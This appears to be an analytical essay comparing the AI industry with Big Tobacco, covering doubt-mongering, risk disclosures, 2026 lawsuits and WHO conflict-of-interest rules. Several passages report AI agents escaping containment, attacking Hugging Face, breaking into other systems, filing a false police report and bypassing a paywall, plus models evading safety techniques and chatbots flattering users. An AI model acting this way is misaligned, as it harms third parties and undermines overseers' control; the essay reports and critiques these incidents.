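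### The search for the same strategy in AI

The definition of manufactured doubt is hard to apply to superintelligence because doubt is dishonest only if the person spreading it has reason to know better. By 1964 the evidence on smoking was overwhelming, but researchers still disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, so an executive who doubts that it would be may be sincere.

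In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether scepticism about superintelligence could become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which is intended to improve understanding, from politicized scepticism, which is intended to serve other goals, such as avoiding regulation. He expected politicized scepticism to work well if companies tried it, because nobody can test a technology that does not exist yet and because Google and Facebook control much of what people read. But he found very little of it. Only two of the 45 artificial general intelligence projects in a survey he cited dismissed the risks. He mentioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as a possible case, but acknowledged that claims about his motives might be conjecture. Baum was warning about what companies might do later, so his paper is not evidence that any of them had done it.

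Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, collected sceptical remarks about AI's dangers by leaders in the field, including Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that future systems would be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". Park and Tegmark thought such remarks could divide people who have a common interest in resisting AI companies, but said the remarks do not prove that anyone intended this. To show that Ng or LeCun manufactured doubt as tobacco companies did, a critic would need evidence that he privately believed the opposite of what he said.

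To look for financial influence, Abdalla and Abdalla examined the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. For 149 of them, they could determine whether a large technology company had ever funded their research.

| Professors whose funding is known | Funded directly by a large technology company |
|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) |
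| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and student fellowships, the share rose to 84% for all computer scientists and 97% for those who had published on ethics. Most had therefore received money from companies with an interest in the results. But the professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI professors, as one would expect if companies were funding AI research in general rather than buying off their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent, because researchers learned what tobacco companies wanted only from documents that came out in court. They argue that money can bias research without anyone planning it. Their closest evidence of a plan is a leaked instruction telling Google's own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers.

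The most recent accusation concerns demands for more evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unlabelled quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess the source of each. The quotations come from 1965 congressional testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill.

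The resemblance is striking, but people who honestly think the evidence is thin use the same words as people who are stalling. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one camp. They have a stronger case against one article, whose seventeen authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strict rules. Five of them had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI businesses. That is a real failure of disclosure, but it is far less serious than the campaign tobacco executives planned at the Plaza Hotel.

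Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that AI companies hold much of the evidence lawmakers are waiting for, a practical point that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should start with rules that force companies to produce evidence.

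### Executives who announce the danger

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which nonprofits filed against five AI companies in November 2026, quotes AI companies and their leaders on the dangers of AI. Tobacco executives would never have given their critics such quotations. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Google DeepMind published a paper in 2025 on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

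Sources differ in how they report the odds Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given for an AI catastrophe. In the complaint, he puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity as between 10% and 25%. Campaigners who treat these figures as the same are being careless, because things could go very badly without everyone dying.

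In the prospectus for its November 2026 public share sale, first published in October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. It added that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that a catastrophe might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' real systems during tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

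American law requires companies to tell investors about such risks, and shareholders are likely to sue a company that leaves one out. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders feel, though Amodei was not legally required to give odds in interviews. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers very little of the risk to people other than investors. A passage quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, supports him. In it, Anthropic warns that its models could develop too fast for its safety measures, which could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and hurt the business.

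### Why they would say it

One explanation for AI companies' warnings about their own technology is that they are sincere. A small group of researchers was writing about the dangers before DeepMind opened in 2010, and OpenAI's founders gave those dangers as a reason for starting the company. Employees have also made sacrifices to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose millions of dollars in shares to be free to criticize the company.

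In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, said his former colleague was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in a post quoted by The State of AI. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably do what people intend. His post is hard to read as a sales pitch, especially a few weeks before the prospectus came out. But it is better evidence of what researchers believe than of what executives believe, and the executives who say they are afraid have kept building.

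Another explanation is marketing. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and a company that worries about this in public looks like the right one to buy it from. The State of AI argues that talking about extinction did Anthropic little harm for years and helped it stand out from rivals. The company's founders mentioned both the power and the danger in their letter to shareholders, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

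But if warning about AI's dangers helped sell it, more companies would do so. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have said much less about extinction than Anthropic has. Amodei published a long and very hopeful essay about AI in 2024, when Anthropic was busy raising money and would have had the most reason to stress the dangers if fear attracted investors. On the web page for its share offering, Anthropic quoted its founders on faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, apparently because investors needed to hear about the benefits. Anthropic may still profit from a reputation for caution, but that reputation is worth little unless customers already think AI has risks.

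A third group of critics thinks the companies want to shape regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that whereas tobacco companies asked for more research into present harms, AI companies talk about future ones so that politicians forget about discrimination and deepfakes. He points to March 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models but did not pause. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules, and Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

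The March letter is poor evidence for this, because a nonprofit organized it and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The final Act also added duties for the most capable general-purpose models that the Commission's first draft did not contain, which would be an odd result if the campaign was meant to escape regulation. Kayser-Bril has no internal documents either, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was working than that they planned it in secret.

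A stronger argument is that companies wanted to choose their own rules. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system for powerful models, which a rich company could satisfy more easily than a new one. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to lighten the AI Act. Baum had already suggested in 2018 that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their green credentials.

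These motives can coexist in one company or one person. The evidence is strongest for sincerity, at least among researchers, because some of them have given up money and jobs.

### From deceit to recklessness

Openness about the dangers of AI largely protects AI companies from the charge of concealment that disgraced the tobacco industry. Campaigners can't reveal that Anthropic secretly knew AI might be catastrophic when Anthropic has told its own shareholders. But the same statements support a charge of recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk to others without good reason. The remark about insurance also helps the critics, because if no insurer could pay for a catastrophe, the public would bear the cost of a risk the company takes for profit.

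It is harder to convince people of recklessness than of deceit, though. Someone who thinks smoking is fairly harmless can still be angry that Philip Morris lied about it, but someone who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction may just find Anthropic pretentious for warning about it. Developers would also justify taking the risk by citing their less careful competitors.

The old charge of concealment could still return over particular incidents, because a company that admits a general danger may be tempted to hide a specific accident. According to the complaint, OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped and hacked another company's platform in July 2026. That delay is alarming, but it was ignorance rather than concealment. If a developer knew of such an escape and kept quiet, campaigners could expose the lie and use it even with people who doubt that AI will kill anyone.

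### Whether admitting a danger makes it normal

People may also get used to a danger they hear about constantly. Anthropic (2026) announced an offer price of $83 a share on 18 November. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, 34% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). By then, investors had been able to read about existential risk for more than three weeks.

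That doesn't prove they had stopped taking the danger seriously. An investor could believe the warning and still buy, since selling the shares would not save anyone from extinction. But a prospectus probably does make the danger look more ordinary by listing human extinction alongside staff turnover and cloud computing bills. The US securities regulator let the sale go ahead because its job is to make sure companies disclose their risks, not to decide whether those risks are acceptable, but to a casual observer its decision can look like approval.

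Cigarette warnings offer some support for this worry. American packs have carried a health warning since 1966, and smokers tend to notice a warning less the longer it stays the same. The warnings also helped the companies, which could argue that smokers knew the risk and had chosen to take it. AI developers cannot make that argument about a catastrophe, because most of the people killed would not have chosen to take the risk.

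Repeated warnings could just as easily hurt the companies after an accident, since participants in the Engagious focus groups took such warnings more seriously once they had heard of a real incident. If a serious disaster follows, the companies' years of public statements will show that they had foreseen the danger.

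## Lawsuits and the internal documents they force into the open

Much of what campaigners know about tobacco executives' private views comes from documents their companies had to hand over in lawsuits. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents during a stage before trial called discovery. A plaintiff whose case survives the first motions can demand memos, emails and unpublished research, and can question staff under oath. But judges often let companies keep this material confidential, and a company that settles early may never have to produce it.

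### Why smokers kept losing

Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families filed roughly 800 suits against American cigarette companies. They won two at trial, and appeals courts reversed both. The companies argued that nobody could prove what had caused one person's cancer, and that the smoker had chosen to smoke. They also refused to settle. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, said in 1988 that the company won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

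Rose Cipollone of New Jersey sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, although it held her 80% responsible for her illness. An appeals court threw out the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on cigarette warnings blocked many claims that companies should have warned smokers better, and the family dropped the suit.

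### A stolen box and a new kind of plaintiff

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages of internal Brown & Williamson documents. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied them. In a 1963 memo included in the box, Addison Yeaman, the company's top lawyer, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Brown & Williamson sued to get the papers back and lost, and in 1995 the university put them online.

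In the same month that Glantz received the box, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the industry for what the state had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The industry's usual defences worked badly against him. Because the plaintiff was the state rather than a smoker, the companies could not tell a jury that it had accepted the risk. The state also did not have to explain why any particular patient fell ill, because it could use statistics to show how much smoking added to its overall bills. And unlike the Cipollones, it could afford years of litigation. More than forty states eventually sued, but the companies settled before any jury ruled on Moore's theory.

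Minnesota's lawsuit did the most to make the tobacco companies' internal documents public. Its attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, sued together with the health insurer Blue Cross and considered getting documents as important as getting money. The companies had to produce more than 30 million pages. They withheld many other documents, claiming they were confidential legal advice, but the judge ordered the release of about 39,000 of them after finding evidence that the companies had used lawyers to hide fraud. The trial began in January 1998 and ended in May, when the companies settled for more than $6 billion just before the jury was due to deliberate. The settlement also required them to keep document depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, open to the public, which prevented them from taking the documents back.

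### What the 1998 settlement bought

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the 46 states that had not already settled. They agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years, with payments that continue indefinitely and vary with cigarette sales. The agreement also banned tobacco advertising on billboards and public transport, and restricted sports marketing and sponsorship (Shahid 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). The companies gave up cartoon characters and branded merchandise, closed their lobby group and their research council, and agreed to put the documents they had produced in the lawsuits on public websites.

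Critics say the companies got a bargain. They escaped claims that might have bankrupted them, and raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer argued in 1998 that such a deal is really a cigarette tax that smokers pay. The deal also protected the big companies from cheaper rivals, since states passed laws making manufacturers outside the agreement set aside a similar sum for every cigarette they sold. And the states gained a financial interest in the industry's survival, because their budgets came to rely on the payments.

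The agreement's defenders can answer that raising prices is one of the surest ways to reduce smoking, whoever pays. American cigarette sales fell from about 459 billion in 1998 to about 174 billion in 2022, although taxes, smoking bans and vaping also contributed. Without the laws on outside manufacturers, smokers could have switched to cheap brands whose makers paid nothing. The settlement also left individual smokers free to sue, and thousands later did in Florida. But it left the companies profitable and legal, and a state that wanted to end the industry would have had to refuse the money and risk losing at trial.

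### What the documents made possible

In 1999 the Justice Department brought a more ambitious suit under the racketeering law that prosecutors use against the Mafia, and demanded $280 billion in past profits. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law allowed only remedies that prevent future wrongdoing, so Judge Gladys Kessler could not take the money when she ruled against the tobacco companies in 2006. She barred them from using words such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered them to publish corrections. The companies began running the corrections in newspapers and on television in November 2017, after eleven years of appeals.

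Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 opinion in United States v. Philip Morris ran to more than 1,600 pages and quoted heavily from internal papers that earlier suits had uncovered. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps a searchable archive of more than 14 million tobacco industry documents, which researchers have used for over a thousand publications. World Health Organization investigators used the documents to show that companies had tried to undermine the organization's work. Smokers' lawyers could use them to show juries what executives had known decades earlier, instead of starting from nothing.

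The documents probably did more than the payments to delegitimize the industry. A fine can look like an ordinary business expense, but the executives' own words gave people a reason to distrust everything the companies said afterwards.

### Climate suits and the Boulder case

American cities and states have tried to repeat this against oil companies since 2017. They claim the companies deceived the public about climate change and should pay for things such as sea walls and flood damage. For years the two sides mainly fought over whether state or federal courts should hear the cases. Judges have dismissed suits by Baltimore, New York City and New Jersey. Hawaii's supreme court let Honolulu's suit go ahead in 2023, and the US Supreme Court later declined to hear the companies' appeal.

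Boulder County, Colorado, and the city of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. They say the companies' fossil fuel sales made local fires, droughts and floods worse and created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed in 2025, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal. The main issue is whether federal law blocks state-law claims over emissions that cross state and national borders. No plaintiff in a climate suit like this one had won a verdict when the Supreme Court took the case, and a ruling for the companies could end most such suits before any reaches a jury.

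Even if the oil companies win, AI developers will not automatically have the same defence, because Boulder wants money for a global problem to which almost everyone has contributed, while California can point to one company's computers. But Congress could give them one. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that a comprehensive AI bill is before Congress with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. If its final version overrides state law, developers could use it against state suits much as cigarette makers used the warning-label law against the Cipollones.

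### Meta settles

The technology industry's nearest equivalent to the tobacco settlement came on 26 August 2026, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Four states had accused Meta of harming children, and their case had gone to trial in Oakland eight days earlier. A separate deal with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

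Under Meta's settlement with the states, users under 18 will by default be limited to two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and will have no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Shahid adds that Meta must stop sending them notifications during school hours and offer a non-personalized feed. The states will spend the settlement money on services such as crisis support and after-school programmes, according to Bomey (2026), in *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety*.

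Meta will also withhold about $5.3 billion of its settlement money until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay a similar sum (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms*). Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty for imposing rules on rivals and could find no precedent for it. TikTok then promised Alabama $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. The tobacco agreement also dealt with competitors, but through laws that state legislatures had to pass.

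The settlement stopped a trial that was going badly for Meta. Jackson (2026) points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Mark Zuckerberg never had to testify and no jury gave a verdict. Some damaging material was already public. In filings unsealed in November 2025, a Meta employee worried that burying research on users' mental health would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". Here an industry's profits do make it harder to stigmatize, because a rich defendant can settle to avoid an embarrassing trial. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, so it could afford to pay a great deal to keep the rest of the evidence out of the courtroom.

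### The agents that escaped

Several of the suits against AI companies draw on incidents in 2026. The best known began in July, when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without supervision, escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents worked together for about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

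More cases followed. Platkin LLP lists cases in which OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and accessed an Australian government health database without authorization. Anthropic's models sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. California says that a swarm of OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

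These incidents varied widely in seriousness, from getting past a paywall to a coordinated attack on another company. Nobody seems to have died or lost a large amount of money in any of them, and critics care about them mainly as evidence that developers cannot contain what they are building.

### The suits of 2026

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. They used the same lawyers and many identical passages but filed in their own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued later that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The two suits filed in November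 concern how companies develop AI, rather than what chatbots tell their users.

| Plaintiff | Legal theory | Harm alleged | Remedy sought | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (1 June), against OpenAI and Altman | Misleading the public about a dangerous product | Shootings, self-harm, addicted children | Penalties; outside oversight of new models | Request for oversight pending in mid-November |
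| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (14 October), against OpenAI | Consumer protection law; privacy law in some states | Suicide, violence, delusions, bad medical advice, misuse of children's data | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages, limits on self-improving models | Early stage, in eight courts |
| Texas (October), against OpenAI and Altman | Consumer protection law | Harmful advice; addicted children | State law allows penalties and court orders | Early stage |
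| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (12 November), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | Unfair competition law, on the ground that the companies create a public nuisance | Escaped agents; risk of catastrophe | A halt to frontier development | Early stage |
| California (16 November), against OpenAI | Public nuisance; unfair competition law | The Hugging Face attack and other losses of control | Court orders to end the danger; civil penalties | Early stage |

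The eight states mostly accuse OpenAI of what other states accused Meta of, such as designing a product to keep children hooked. They say ChatGPT flatters users and imitates compassion so that people will trust it and stay longer. But some of the demands they have put before the same judges go much further, including restricting the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa has also brought a separate claim over the testing of agents.

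In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, so the court can still decide whether the company should be free to end such pauses on its own.

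OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California was singling out one company for a problem that every major lab has found. He responded to Florida in much the same way and called for rules that cover the whole industry. His point is reasonable, given Anthropic's own incidents, though Meta made the same argument about teenagers who use several apps. It also suggests that OpenAI might like a settlement that binds its competitors.

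### What has come out so far

The safety suits have made few internal documents public. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. The most useful disclosure is the admission of more than 80 losses of control, but it doesn't describe what happened in them.

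Co-founder Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-making company has exposed far more, including early emails and private notes by the company's president, Greg Brockman. It also produced testimony by Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, who had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". These papers damage Altman, but they are mostly about money, trust and control of the company, and none resembles Yeaman's memo.

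Lawsuits against AI companies may not uncover a memo revealing a hidden danger, since AI executives have announced the danger themselves. Discovery could be more useful on particular incidents. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The company was careless if its engineers missed the signs, but reckless if managers saw them and kept testing, and the managers' emails would show whether they did.

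### Proving that AI did the harm

Causation is fairly easy to prove for the escaped agents, though many smokers lost their cases over it. Nobody can say which company's cigarettes gave a woman cancer if she smoked several brands, or whose oil caused a flood in Colorado. But OpenAI accepts that its models attacked Hugging Face, and computers keep records of what agents do. OpenAI might argue that nobody told the agents to attack. California answers that the attack was foreseeable, because the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

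It is harder to prove that a chatbot caused a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in 2025 after he died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had misused the product. Tobacco companies said something similar about smokers. But Raine's parents have a record of the conversations, a kind of evidence that smokers lacked. Stan reports that courts have also refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. This American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, and it has helped social media companies defend themselves.

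Jurors can also picture a victim like Raine. Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen suits that one advocacy group had helped file against OpenAI before it added four more in October. Such cases can make people angry with a company, as smokers' cases eventually did. But they invite the wrong remedy for campaigners against superintelligence, because OpenAI could add parental controls, limit teenagers' hours of use and pay the families, and then train its next model as before. The escaped agents are much more relevant to superintelligence, but their victims are a technology company, a library and some government databases.

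### Suing over a catastrophe that has not happened

Tobacco plaintiffs sued over people who were already sick, and Boulder is suing over fires and floods that have already happened. Public Citizen and its allies want a court to prevent harm that may never occur. American judges can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but they generally want proof that serious harm is very likely and will come fairly soon. Amodei's odds of a catastrophe are alarming, but they don't specify when or how it would happen, or which company's model would cause it.

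The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves, which California has required of private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law since 2004. An organization can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff and money to respond to the conduct it complains of, but the companies are likely to dispute that showing. The attorney general does not have to meet the test, so California's suit may survive even if the nonprofits' suit fails. The companies also face a suit by subscribers who accuse them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

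Past incidents make it easier to ask a court for precautions than for a halt. After more than 80 losses of control, a judge could reasonably conclude that OpenAI will lose control again, and order it to monitor its tests properly and report escapes promptly. Inferring a risk of human extinction from a break-in at Hugging Face is a much bigger step, and an order to stop building frontier models would affect businesses and governments that depend on them. Even California does not ask for such an order. In its complaint, it praises AI's potential in medicine and science before accusing OpenAI of recklessness. No attorney general felt the need to praise cigarettes in this way.

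A win for California could therefore still disappoint people who want to delegitimize the industry, since OpenAI could advertise its compliance with court-ordered safeguards. The records of the 80 escapes would do more lasting harm to the company's reputation, but the public will see them only if California insists on publication before it settles, as Minnesota did.

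## Keeping an industry out of policymaking

The internal documents that lawsuits exposed helped persuade governments that cigarette companies should have no part in writing smoking rules. In 2001 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), cited its investigators' finding that the industry acted with the "express intention of subverting" public health policy. Two years later governments adopted the WHO's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 of the treaty requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law.

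### The rules, applied to a cigarette tax

Article 5.3 is a single sentence, so in November 2008 the treaty's members adopted guidelines on how to carry it out. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy. Cigarettes are addictive and lethal, so the companies will lose customers if a policy works well. The table shows what the main rules would mean for a finance ministry drafting a cigarette tax.

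| Subject | Rule | At the finance ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Meet the industry only when regulating it strictly requires this, and in public where possible | Officials decline a private lunch but hold a public hearing |
| Disclosure | Make companies report their production, revenue, marketing and lobbying | The ministry orders companies to hand over sales figures, and fines them for false ones |
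| Partnerships | Reject voluntary agreements and bills that the industry helped to write | It turns down a company's draft bill, and its offer to fight smuggling in return for a lower rate |
| Gifts | Accept no payments, gifts or services | Nobody takes a free trip to a cigarette factory |
| Jobs | Keep industry employees off advisory groups, and make officials declare past and planned tobacco jobs | An adviser who used to work for Philip Morris says so before starting |
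| Favours | Give no tax exemptions or other incentives | State-owned cigarette makers pay the same tax as private ones |

Under the guidelines, a company can still object to a tax at a hearing or in the newspapers, but it can't help write the bill. Governments are also told to refuse the industry's charity and to ban its political donations or require their disclosure. They face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, since they are only "encouraged" to follow them as far as their own law permits.

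### How well governments follow them

Many governments follow the rules badly. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) ranked 100 countries using scores from local campaign groups, with higher scores for more interference. Brunei had the lowest score, 14. The Dominican Republic (98), Switzerland (96) and the United States (94) had the highest, and none of the three had joined the treaty. Of the 90 countries with earlier scores, 46 had got worse and 34 had improved. Only nine countries had written Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws.

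One reason is that few officials outside health ministries have heard of the article, so companies approach the ministries for finance, trade and farming. Assunta found that at least ten governments delayed or abandoned tobacco tax increases under industry pressure. In Argentina, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it, a man who had worked at Philip Morris's local subsidiary for almost 30 years became head of the national mint and influenced the drafting of tobacco tax rules. In Uganda, where Article 5.3 is part of national law, a parliamentary committee invited British American Tobacco and its allies to comment on tobacco taxes in April 2025.

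Access to officials does not always get an industry what it wants, though. British American Tobacco repeatedly visited Chilean tax officials to oppose a tax increase, but the finance ministry proposed one anyway.

The index is a useful collection of cases but a questionable measure of interference, because it also gives governments better scores for adopting policies that campaigners like. New Zealand fell from second place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025. According to RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025), a main reason was the repeal of a law that would have stopped anyone born from 2009 onwards from ever buying cigarettes. The tobacco industry welcomed the repeal, but a government can repeal a law for reasons other than industry pressure.

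### Front groups and "smoke-free" companies

Companies that officials refuse to meet can work through people who are harder to turn away. Members of parliament are the most useful because rules for civil servants often don't bind them. In Slovenia, 38 members proposed delaying plain cigarette packs by three years. The country's anti-corruption commission later released documents showing that the members had copied tobacco lobbyists' arguments into the bill's explanatory notes.

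Front groups can be harder to identify. Assunta describes how an association for "tobacco harm reduction" got Panama's ban on e-cigarettes overturned in court, and how an association of cigarette workers in Bangladesh petitioned the prime minister to withdraw taxes on bidis, cheap hand-rolled cigarettes. Workers can sincerely fear for their jobs and still be lobbying on their employer's behalf. An official who refuses to hear them may be protecting health policy or ignoring poor people with a real grievance.

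Companies also present themselves as part of the solution. Philip Morris International says it wants a "smoke-free future" and sells devices that heat tobacco without burning it. In 2017 it announced funding for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and the WHO told governments not to work with the foundation. Some politicians have been more welcoming. In May 2023 a Brazilian senator went on a sponsored trip to the company's heated tobacco plant in Italy. That October she introduced a bill to legalize e-cigarettes and admitted that the industry had helped draft it.

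This branding has some basis, because a smoker who switches completely to e-cigarettes almost certainly takes in fewer toxic chemicals. If a company's new product really is safer, the company's interests no longer conflict entirely with public health, and officials may want its data. Assunta nevertheless treats the 46 national bans on e-cigarettes and heated tobacco as successful resistance to the industry.

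### Why the climate talks have no such rule

Fossil fuel companies attend the annual UN climate summits, known as COPs, in large numbers. Campaigners counted at least 1,770 fossil fuel lobbyists at the 2024 summit, according to allAfrica's *COP Lobbyists Disclosure Requirements a Huge Win for People Over Polluters* (2025). Arab News' *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* (2025) reported 1,602 at the 2025 summit, about one in 25 participants and the highest share yet.

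The newest count, Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026), found 103 companies and lobby groups with a record of obstructing climate policy at the November 2026 summit in Turkey. Sixty were from the fossil fuel industry, but the others included banks and Amazon, so comparing the total with earlier counts can't show whether oil and gas lobbyists had become more or less common. Thirty-one delegates from these companies and groups sat on countries' official negotiating teams. Sabido (2026), in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, reported that European governments brought fewer fossil fuel lobbyists. But Italy brought 50 industry representatives, up from 12 a year earlier, according to Anderson (2026), in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*.

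The talks have some conflict-of-interest rules, which require members of certain specialist committees to declare their interests and step aside when a decision affects them. But U4's *Who controls COP30?* (2025) points out that these rules do not cover national delegates or observers.

Developing countries led by Ecuador tried to limit fossil fuel influence on the UN climate talks at a meeting in Bonn in 2017. Inside Climate News' *Fight Over Fossil Fuel Influence in Climate Talks Ends With Murky Compromise* reports that the chief American delegate called their effort "well intentioned but deeply misguided". Australia's ambassador argued that business was driving the technology and investment the transition needed. In *Climate change—UN fails to address industry influence*, Ruff (2017), who attended with a campaign group, lists the European Union, Canada, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the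 other opponents. The final text did not contain the words "conflict of interest".

The opponents could win because the climate talks work by consensus. Many governments also reject the idea of an irreconcilable conflict, and some of them own oil companies. The tobacco guidelines bar even state-owned cigarette makers from national delegations, and a similar climate rule would stop Saudi Arabia from bringing Saudi Aramco staff. The Australian argument has some merit, because people can quit smoking without tobacco companies' help, but a country replacing its power stations may need energy companies' engineers. It could still consult them at home without taking them to negotiations.

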